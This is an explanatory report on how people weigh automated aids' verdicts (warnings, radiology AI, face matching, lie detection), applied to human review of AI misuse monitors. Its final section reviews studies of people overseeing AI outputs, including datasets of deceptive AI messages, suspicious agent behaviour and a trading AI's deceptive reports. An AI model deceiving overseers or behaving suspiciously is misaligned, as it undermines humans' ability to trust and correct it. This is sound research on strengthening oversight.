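Some experiments include an aid whose verdict is unrelated to the truth. The correct weight for that verdict is zero, so any response to it can only make detection worse. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students made decisions in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning indicator. They responded somewhat less to less valid warnings, but they kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. Worthless warnings were particularly hard to ignore when the display combined them with the evidence students had to judge.

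A companion experiment, reported in Maltz and Meyer (2001), *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, gave a more reassuring result. Participants briefly saw a number representing a temperature and had to decide whether to continue or halt production. A green or red cue appeared before each number. People tended to ignore worthless and poor cues and to rely only on very accurate ones. But having cues of any quality changed how much risk they took.

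Meyer and Kuchar cite both studies as evidence that people continue to respond to worthless warnings. Meyer's findings support this more clearly than Maltz and Meyer's. Maltz and Meyer's experiment differed in showing the cue before the number and in showing the number so briefly that people had to concentrate on it. That may have made the cue easier to ignore, although the two experiments differed in other ways too.

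People can also give an informative aid too much weight. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1974 study by Ingleby in which people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether it was likely. They usually gave the cue too little weight. But when the cue was very accurate, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely more on the cue, even though the sound alone was still the better evidence. An aid can therefore lower the person's own d′, which the standard two-cutoff model assumes is fixed.

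### How one habit produces both mistakes

People give good aids too little weight and worthless aids too much, and both errors come from adjusting their cutoffs too little. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", where beta is the likelihood ratio at a person's cutoff. According to Meyer and Kuchar, it also appears in unaided tasks, and researchers have found it in factory inspection, dental X-ray reading and military target detection.

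A hypothetical person with a d′ of 2 gets 84.1% of cases right alone. Even with a worthless aid, this person requires evidence three times as strong in unflagged cases as in flagged ones. The person widens that gap as the aid improves, but only by a third of the warranted amount on a logarithmic scale. The table assumes that true and false cases are equally common and that the aid makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

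| Aid is right | Warranted factor | Factor the person uses | Weight on the flag | Pair is right | Best possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3.0 | Too high at any value | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| 60% | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| 85% | 32 | 9.5 | 0.65 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 96% | 576 | 25 | 0.51 | 94.9% | 96.6% |

The pair does worse than the person alone when the aid is worthless, and worse than the aid alone when the aid is 96% accurate. With aids between these extremes, the pair does better than either the person or the aid alone. The pattern resembles that of the 2020 experiment, with almost no gain from the 60% aid and the largest waste with the best one.

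The warranted factor grows very fast as an aid approaches perfection. It rises from 32 to 576 when the aid improves from 85% to 96%. A person who adjusts to the percentages themselves will fall further short of the warranted factor as the aid improves.

### Attempts to help people use the aid

Showing a strength rating with an aid's verdict did not clearly help people use the aid better. In two of their three 2017 experiments, Bartlett and McCarley had the aid display a rating with each verdict, such as "Orange 2.14", and told participants that verdicts with higher ratings were more likely to be right. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments, and by 0.55 in the one without ratings. Given the statistical uncertainty, the ratings may have helped modestly, but participants performed far below the level the ratings made possible.

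Participants could have done much better with a simple rule that Bartlett and McCarley suggest, which is to follow the aid when its rating is high and trust their own judgment otherwise. For a person with a d′ of 2.2, the best cutoff is a rating of about 0.6. The rating is above this cutoff about 83% of the time, and in those cases the aid is more likely to be right than the person. Following this rule would give a combined d′ of about 3.5, compared with the 2.7 that participants achieved. Bartlett and McCarley think participants may have ignored the ratings to save effort.

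Instead of hoping that reviewers will discover that rule, a company can build it into the system by sending them only the doubtful flags.

Making an aid's rating easier to understand may not help people use it. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested raw values, likelihood ratios and confidence ratings, and then confidence expressed in words, with or without a visual display. Performance was similar with all of them and close to that of the least efficient models. The failure of the likelihood ratio is the most striking, because it is exactly the number needed to apply Bayes' theorem.

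Incentives made little difference either. In the third of the 2017 experiments, people gained five points for each correct answer, lost five for each mistake, and saw a running total on the screen. The aid's benefit was 0.10 larger than in the matching experiment without points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Points without money are a weak incentive, however, and Bartlett and McCarley note that stronger ones might work.

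McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people combined their judgments with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. So the poor results with aids probably don't come from a general inability to use a second opinion.

A monitor may help a reviewer more by pointing to the evidence than by rating it. Meyer and Kuchar describe Murrell's 1977 experiment, in which people looked for a longer line among 16 lines arranged in four groups. A cue that a long line was present somewhere didn't help them, but one that named the group did. A monitor that marks the suspicious passage in a long conversation gives the second kind of cue. It saves the reviewer some searching and lets them judge the passage for themselves instead of deciding how far to trust a rating.

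### When targets are rare

In most of these experiments, both answers were about equally common. Misuse is rare, as are the targets in cancer screening and airport security. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of those targets well below 1%. People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one artificial baggage-screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers have also found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers, and training doesn't remove it.

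When targets are rare, a higher miss rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because rarity raises the best cutoff for reporting a target. The best cutoff is lower when a miss would do serious harm, so people who respond to how seldom they see a target, but not enough to how harmful a miss would be, will miss too many.

Rare targets can also make people stop looking too soon. *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, by Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, describes a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which people searching for rare targets require more evidence before saying "yes" and also give up the search earlier. Lowering the cutoff wouldn't correct for giving up early, because a reviewer who stops after the first screen of a long conversation never sees the evidence on the next.

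The cutoff doesn't always rise when targets become rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier experiments in which people became more willing to say "yes" as targets became rarer, as if they had widened their idea of what counted as one. Telling people after each decision whether they were right can affect which way the cutoff moves. The direction is hard to predict for misuse reviewers because they get only some of this feedback. They may hear about a mistaken ban because the user appeals, but an attacker they clear has no reason to tell them.

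A reviewer facing rare misuse should raise the cutoffs for flagged and unflagged cases by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. Kneeland and colleagues mention a more likely reaction, that someone who sees targets less than 2% of the time will start to assume the aid's alerts are false alarms. If the reviewer demands more evidence for flagged cases but keeps the old standard for unflagged ones, the gap shrinks and the reviewer gives the flag less weight.

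Few experiments have combined rare targets with an automated aid. Kneeland and colleagues did so by having people quickly judge the length of a bar while its color showed the aid's recommendation. The aid improved people's d′ but slowed them down, and it made them less efficient by a measure that accounts for speed. The results depended heavily on the order in which people saw the different displays, so they are a weak basis for predictions. The baggage-screening study varied how common knives were, and its participants used the aid about equally badly however common they were.

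Timing seems to matter more. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared showing an aid's marks together with a breast X-ray and showing them only after people had searched the image themselves. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms, so their d′ was higher. When Kunar let people choose whether to call up the marks, they seldom did.

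The equivalent in misuse review would be to let reviewers read a conversation before they see the monitor's verdict. That is easy in open review. In confirm-only review, a company can't hide the flag, because reviewers know that every case in the queue has one, but it could still withhold the monitor's score and reasons until the reviewer has formed a view.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the targets: inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, which would happen if the bursts had mainly lowered people's cutoffs. A company that wants fewer misses and can tolerate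 more false alarms might still find this method useful.

### From dots to conversations

The dot experiments isolate how people combine an aid's verdict with their own evidence. Participants did worse than the aid even though they knew its exact accuracy, learned the right answer after every case, and made mistakes unrelated to the aid's. Misuse reviewers usually lack these advantages, so the results give a fairly strong reason to expect them to give a good monitor's verdict too little weight. The same tendency appears with numbers, sounds, lines and X-ray images.

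Professional experience may not prevent this mistake. Flinders University lists a 2024 conference paper by Bartlett and McCarley titled *Experts and Non-Experts Use Diagnostic Aids Inefficiently*. Experts could still differ from students in how large the mistake is, and the weight of 0.48 comes from one task and one aid, so that weight would be a poor basis for predicting how many cases a particular team of reviewers will lose.

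It is also uncertain how longer practice would affect reviewers. Each person in the dot experiments had the aid for 150 images, including practice, so the aid would have been wrong only about ten times. Performance improved with experience in both Meyer's experiment and Maltz and Meyer's. A reviewer who works with the same monitor for a year might learn its weaknesses, such as flagging crime fiction, and overrule it only where it tends to fail. But the reviewer would need to find out which flags were correct, because a year of practice without that information could just as easily strengthen a bad habit.

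Reviewing text also differs from judging images of dots, where a student who looks for longer sees the same dots. The aid in these experiments never explained its verdicts, but a monitor's output can include the sentence that triggered a flag. A reviewer can check whether that sentence is dialogue from a novel and look at the account's history, so reviewers may have good grounds for overruling the monitor more often than the students overruled the aid.

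## Experiments on medical, identity and security screening

Unlike the students who judged coloured dots, radiologists train for years and often know things about a patient that an image-reading AI doesn't. In a detailed experiment with professional radiologists, predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them did not improve their performance on average, even though their training and extra information should help them decide when to overrule it. A large trial of breast screening did find better detection with AI support, but it never tested the AI alone.

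### Chest X-rays read with an AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues, whose formal account of double counting appeared earlier, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. Depending on the condition, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

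The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and did not use patients' histories. It gave a probability for each possible finding, which is more informative than a flag. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of its output and learned how it compared with other radiologists. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most such findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists read all 324 cases, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The specialists had the patient's history, which makes this standard slightly harder for the AI to meet. The main results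 held under several other definitions of the right answer.

The AI's area under the curve, which summarises hits and false alarms at every cutoff, was 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with a radiologist's own probabilities reached 0.88. If the bell curves have equal widths, these areas correspond to d′ values of about 1.5 and 1.7, so even ideal teamwork would have added only about 0.2 to the AI's d′.

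On average, a radiologist's probability was 0.22 away from the right answer, which was either 0 or 1. Having the patient's history reduced this error by 4.0%. Having the AI's predictions didn't significantly reduce it, with or without the history. Radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer to read each case with the predictions. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to any of these results.

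The aided radiologists therefore did about as well as unaided ones, and most would have done better by copying the AI, even though they had useful information that it lacked.

### When the AI's predictions helped and when they did harm

The average effect of zero combines large effects in both directions. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was nearly certain that a finding was absent, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. The predictions also helped in cases where the radiologist would have been unsure without them, and reduced accuracy where the radiologist would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

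Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.87, where 1 is correct for independent evidence. Dividing the first by the second gives a weight on the AI's output of about 0.30, lower than the 0.48 in the dot experiments. But the radiologists and the AI read the same X-rays, so their evidence overlapped. A model in which the radiologists ignored this overlap fitted their answers best.

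This can lead a radiologist to adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow on a lung, and the AI puts the chance of a finding at 40%. If the AI usually gives such shadows 70%, the lower figure should be reassuring. But a radiologist who knows only that most patients have no such finding may take it as a warning. Consistent with this, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own probabilities, although using the prediction correctly would have lowered them.

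Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by comparing the correct adjustment with the one that would be correct if the AI's evidence were independent. A negative change means the AI's predictions reduced the radiologists' error.

| Correct adjustment, compared with the one for independent evidence | Share of cases | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 24.7% | −0.111 |
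| Same direction, but smaller | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Opposite direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

These changes, weighted by their share of cases, add up to almost zero because the AI helped a lot in a quarter of cases and did a little harm in the rest.

### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

Pairing radiologists with the AI is the best choice in few cases. The AI did better alone even where its predictions helped radiologists most, and radiologists did better without its predictions where it was uncertain.

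Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs. They put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 per patient and, based on the radiologists' decisions, treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division saves about $5 of reading time per patient compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything, and its mistakes do less harm.

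If radiologists used the AI perfectly, the share of cases that should go to the radiologist and AI together would rise steeply once a miss cost more than $100. But even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because a perfect user would never overrule it in those.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since proposed separate roles for AI and radiologists. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models. In two, the AI and the radiologist handle different stages of the work. In the third, the AI decides some cases, a radiologist decides others, and both work on the rest. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test these models in pilot programmes first.

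The X-ray experiment supports sending misuse reviewers only the doubtful cases and suggests hiding the monitor's score from them. The evidence is stronger for letting the monitor clear cases on its own than for letting it act on them. A monitor's strongest flags are those with probabilities above 80%, but the X-ray AI rarely gave probabilities that high, so there were too few such cases to compare it reliably with radiologists.

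### A trial in which AI support improved detection

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. Half had their breast X-rays read with AI support, and half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. AI support therefore raised d′ from about 2.8 to 3.0.

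The other cancers, called interval cancers, were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists also did 44% less reading in the AI group.

The rise in the hit rate may overstate the benefit. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. The trial assigned women at random, so the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers at the start. Yet the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found later. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. However, the hit rate was also higher for invasive cancers, which are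 more dangerous than those confined to where they began.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety report on the same trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, explains how the radiologists used the AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unmarked and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to call back women in the highest 1% of risk for more tests, except for obvious false positives.

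The trial used open review with a graded flag, and a second reviewer for the strongest flags. A radiologist always made the final decision. No arm tested the AI alone, and the researchers never ran the AI on the standard group's images. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening did better than two radiologists, but not whether it did better than the AI would have alone.

The safety report's figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group allow a rough comparison between the actual process and the AI alone at one cutoff. If the AI had called back every woman with a score of 10, it would have called back 2,875, including 208 whose cancer the radiologists found. In earlier studies, about 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10, which would add around 28 here, for a total of about 236. The actual process found 244 cancers and called back only 861 women, so it did better than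 the AI alone would have at that cutoff. At a higher cutoff, the AI alone would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, and the report doesn't give enough detail to compare the two at equal numbers of callbacks.

The radiologists had information that the AI lacked. At least 125 of the 861 callbacks were for symptoms that women had reported, such as a lump. The radiologists also dismissed many strong flags. They called back 189 women from the 490 examinations in the highest-risk group, and 136 of those women had cancer.

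Several features of the trial could explain why it had better results than the chest X-ray experiment. Radiologists were told to give a lot of weight to the strongest flags, those in the highest 1%. The marks showed them where to look, and they saw the marks only after searching for themselves, the order that worked better in Kunar's experiment. High-risk examinations also got a second reader. The trial changed all of these at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

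### A study that measured AI alone

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did measure how well an AI would have screened by itself. It covered 55,581 women. The table shows its results, as reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| Who read the images | Cancers found, of 269 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

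One radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone and 11 more than two radiologists did. The AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists but raised 44% fewer false alarms (768 per 100,000 women, compared with 1,382).

In this study, the radiologists didn't see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. This design kept the verdicts separate and combined them by a fixed rule, which avoids the errors people make when weighing an AI's advice. But the meeting involved radiologists, so the results for "AI alone" probably include some human review. The total of 269 cancers also leaves out any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

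Separate verdicts from an AI and a human help most when the two miss different cases. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish examinations. When the AI's cutoff was set to match the radiologists' false alarm rate, the AI found 1,273 of 2,033 cancers and the radiologists found 1,291. The totals were close, but the cancers were partly different. The AI found 117 interval cancers that screening as a whole had missed, while the first readers found 39. Of the cancers that screening had detected, the AI found 1,156 and the first readers found 1,252, but this comparison favours radiologists because they had detected those cancers originally.

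### What happens when the AI misses a cancer

A reviewer who relies on a monitor will miss some of the cases that the monitor misses. In a 2026 study, radiologists read 60 breast X-rays with and without AI help. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the X-rays and raised false alarms in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, the radiologists' median hit rate fell from 71% without its help to 39% with it (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*).

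That fall doesn't prove the radiologists gave the AI too much weight, because anyone who makes good use of an accurate aid will do worse when it is wrong. In the earlier worked example with the strong monitor, a reviewer who gave the flag its correct weight found only 12% of the monitor's misses, compared with 69% when working alone, but the pair did better overall. The 60 X-rays included far more AI errors than a radiologist would normally see, so the result can't show whether the AI did more harm than good.

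The radiologists' eye movements are stronger evidence of a problem. They spent less time looking at the images when the AI had missed the cancer. If people search less carefully because the AI marked nothing, they gather less evidence of their own.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the earlier study in which half of the images showed cancer, also tested AI support, and whether the AI helped depends on the measure used. With AI support, the radiologists found 75% of cancers instead of 81%. They missed 39 cancers they had found without the AI and found 16 they had missed without it. But their false alarm rate fell from 33% to 14%, so their d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.75. The AI made them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue but also more reluctant to call an image cancer. In that set of images, it was an improvement only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a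 false alarm.

Few of these mammography studies compare radiologists using an AI with the AI alone. In one that did, the AI alone performed better than the radiologists using it, as vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Wolfe added that the AI could have flagged every cancer in the study while clearing half of the healthy cases. If that held in practice, radiologists could skip the cleared cases without missing any more cancers.

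### Face matching: better algorithms leave harder errors

Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are between people who look very alike. A human reviewer who checks the matches has the same photographs as the algorithm and usually no other information about the faces.

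In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each. Nine pairs were lookalikes that one of four commercial algorithms would accept as a match at some threshold, and three were true matches. The volunteers didn't see the algorithm's verdict, so the experiment measured how well they judged the pairs unaided, not how they used advice.

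At the loosest settings, where the algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest settings, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. Their sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 to 1.24. The paper's discussion says detection dropped by more than half, but according to its figures, detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, and the share of missed errors more than doubled.

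Volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. A system where people check every match would lose those hits. The rejection rate would probably be lower in practice, because Edakoth and colleagues chose true pairs with unusually low similarity scores and because most pairs in the test were false.

Raising the algorithm's threshold would have been a better way to remove false matches. In the photographs used to set the thresholds, tightening the threshold from one false match in 100,000 to one in a million removed 90% of false matches, and the algorithms still missed no more than 1% of true matches. At that strictest threshold, an algorithm would have classified all 12 of its pairs correctly, but this is because Edakoth and colleagues had used its scores to choose them. Photographs taken outside the laboratory are often of worse quality, so algorithms make more mistakes on them and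 reviewers may be more useful.

Reviewers also found some algorithms' errors harder to catch than others'. At the strictest settings, the volunteers' d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 depending on which algorithm made the errors, although all four algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on the same facial features as people do. A company choosing between two equally good misuse monitors could test which one's false flags its reviewers recognise more easily.

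In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people compared faces after seeing a recognition system's verdict. The participants consistently did worse than the system alone. Their results were closest to the least efficient of the benchmark models, as in the dot experiments.

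### X-ray alarms with two or four levels

The wording of an aid's advice can also determine whether the pair does better than the aid alone. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level, and it marked any item it detected with a red rectangle. One version gave only "Danger" or "Safe" as advice. Another could also give "Warning" or "Possible safe" when its confidence was lower.

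With the two-level alarm, the pair's d′ was higher than the aid's at every level of reliability, by about 70%, 41% and 11%. With the four-level alarm and the 90%-reliable aid, the pair's d′ was 1.87, below the aid's 2.56.

The four-level alarm gave the students more information, so they could have done better. At 90% reliability, the aid gave one of its two confident messages for 84 of every 100 images and was right about 80 of them. A student who followed those messages and judged the other 16 images independently would have reached a combined d′ of about 2.7, even with a d′ of only 1 on those harder images. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion.

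Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable aids, but groups of six students are too small to settle this. Zhou also excluded one participant for scoring below the aid, reasoning that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. That could bias the results, because scoring below the aid is one of the outcomes the experiment was meant to detect.

The experiment also had no unaided condition. Zhou estimates that most of the students would have had a d′ of about 2 without help. If so, those with the 70% aid and the two-level alarm, whose d′ was about 1.8, did better than the aid but slightly worse than they would have done alone. The only information they had that the aid lacked was what they could see in the same image.

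### Reluctance to accuse

Detecting lies is closer to misuse review than reading X-rays is, because a positive judgment accuses someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each read ten written statements, some partly false, about events such as an operation or a car accident. Each statement appeared with an AI's verdict and its confidence. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy, which was 89% for one group and 54% for the other.

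With the better model's advice, people's judgments had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. AUC measures how well judgments separate lies from truths, not the percentage of correct answers. These scores correspond to d′ values of about 1.0 and 1.8, so people's ability to tell lies from truth was almost half lower than the model's. With the weaker model's advice, people's AUC was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

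Loconte and colleagues didn't test people without advice, but they cite reviews of earlier research in which people detected lies no better than chance. On that basis, the better model probably helped people a great deal, though they would have done much better by copying it. Unlike the fictitious AI, they had read the statements, but reading them provided little useful evidence. A reviewer who can barely detect the target is wrong nearly every time they overrule a good monitor.

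People changed the model's ratings most when it classified a statement as a lie. They moved the better model's "lie" ratings an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but moved its "truthful" ratings only 3 points towards "lie". The more confident the model was that a statement was a lie, the further they moved its rating.

The scale could explain part of this, since someone who always answers near the middle will be furthest from the most confident verdicts. But the gap should then be equally large for confident verdicts of "truthful", and it wasn't. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse them, and that many overestimate their own ability to spot lies.

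They also describe two earlier experiments. In one, by Kleinberg and Verschuere, a model was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts. In the other, by von Schenk and colleagues, people were less willing to accuse anyone without an algorithm's support. Those who chose to see its verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than those who were shown it automatically.

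A reviewer who hesitates to accuse people will dismiss true flags, which matters most in confirm-only review, where every case comes with an accusation. The participants in the lie-detection experiment knew their answers would not affect anyone. A misuse reviewer may be more hesitant because a wrong ban harms a real user, or less hesitant because a wrong dismissal could let an attack go ahead.

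## Experiments on people overseeing AI outputs

Misuse reviewers read chatbot conversations and, increasingly, records of what AI agents have done for a user. The experiments closest to this work ask people to judge AI-written text and agents' actions, sometimes with another AI's help. Most test whether people can spot errors or unsafe behaviour by AI, and few look at misuse by users, who may be hiding what they are doing. Most also report the percentage of correct answers instead of separate hit and false alarm rates, so it is often unclear whether d′ or the cutoff changed.

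### Errors fixed and errors introduced

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports the largest of these experiments, which covers 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items involve judging whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message is deceptive, or whether an agent is behaving suspiciously. Others test factual knowledge, reasoning or cultural knowledge. The researchers recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

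These groups of three were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Someone who picked the right source whenever either was right would have scored 78.0%.

Two quantities determine how much of that gap a company could capture. On 12.7% of items the AI was wrong and the people were right, so using the human answer would fix an error. On 15.5% the AI was right and the people were wrong, so using the human answer would spoil a correct one. For any set of items where human answers replace the AI's,

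change in accuracy = share of items fixed − share of items spoiled

Replacing the AI's answer with a person's on every item would therefore lower accuracy by 2.8 points. Doing so helps only if a company can find a set of items where people correct more errors than they introduce.

The answers that raters fixed and the answers they spoiled should both be measured as shares of all the items. The raters fixed 37% of Sonnet's errors and spoiled 24% of its correct answers. Because Sonnet gave nearly twice as many correct answers as wrong ones, they spoiled more answers than they fixed.

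The 12.7% probably overstates what reviewers could add to a good monitor, because the researchers chose tasks that AI does poorly. They required a screening model to score below 70%, and rejected a test of spotting backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. On that test, people could have corrected the model on at most 4.2% of items.

People could complement Sonnet better than a second AI could, because the raters' errors overlapped less with Sonnet's (a correlation of 0.41) than those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash did (0.60). On the held-out test items, always picking whichever source was right would give an accuracy of 74.9% with the two AIs, and 78% to 79% with people and either AI.

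Some of this benefit may come from people and Sonnet having different cutoffs rather than different evidence. On one set of household plans, people correctly refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe plan that people accepted. On a set of reports by a trading AI, Sonnet was more suspicious than people. Among the reports people cleared, it wrongly called 31 honest ones deceptive and caught four deceptive ones. A company might get part of this improvement by moving the AI's cutoff.

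### How AI help changed the raters' answers

The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the item into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

Raters' overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But with either kind of help, they corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions. On items the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with smaller questions.

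The table converts these rates into shares of all items.

| Raters | Compared with | Items fixed | Items spoiled | Net change | Score if the right source were always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% | −2.8 | 78.0% |
| With candidate answers | Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | −3.6 | 72.4% |
| Unaided | Gemini | 13.2% | 14.2% | −1.0 | 76.6% |
| With smaller questions | Gemini | 8.0% | 6.9% | +1.1 | 71.4% |

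Both kinds of help made raters agree with the AI more often, so they spoiled fewer of its correct answers but also fixed fewer of its mistakes. With Gemini's smaller questions, raters fixed slightly more answers than they spoiled, and they scored higher than both Gemini and the unaided raters. This is a small case of complementarity, although Sonnet alone still scored higher. As the last column shows, when raters repeat more of the AI's mistakes, even a perfect method of choosing between their answers and the AI's can correct fewer mistakes.

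The household plans are the study's closest test of missed misuse. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 84.9% with smaller questions, and 81.2% with candidate answers. Candidate answers therefore nearly doubled the share of these plans that raters missed, from 10.3% to 18.8%. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so the help may have made raters less suspicious without making them worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

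When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate seldom chose the right one. Only 11% did in the dataset on deceptive messages, and 16% in a dataset on which of two replies a user preferred. Splitting the task into smaller questions often left raters little to do. In the cultural knowledge dataset, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96% of these questions.

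In one example, a chatbot answered a user's question about eating disorders as if the user were male. When the user asked about their own gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. The dataset labels that reply deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's candidates included a confident explanation of why the reply was truthful, with the correct reading as an alternative. Two of the three aided raters chose "truthful".

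The researchers don't claim that the AI help caused these differences. They collected the data for each condition in a separate round and can't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgments of household plans, so a few unusually suspicious raters could account for much of the fall from 89.7%. On two datasets, the comparison AI could search the web, but the AI that helped the raters could not. The drop in corrected errors is more convincing than the result for household plans because it appeared with both kinds of help and across the pooled datasets.

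### Sending low-confidence items to people

An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind did get better results than its AI alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the right answers. The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to search the web, quote evidence, reason about it and give a verdict.

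The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that matched that verdict. For example, if 31 of 50 usable runs returned "accurate", the confidence was 62%.

The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the raters' majority answer was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the raters, which is still below the AI.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' answer for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

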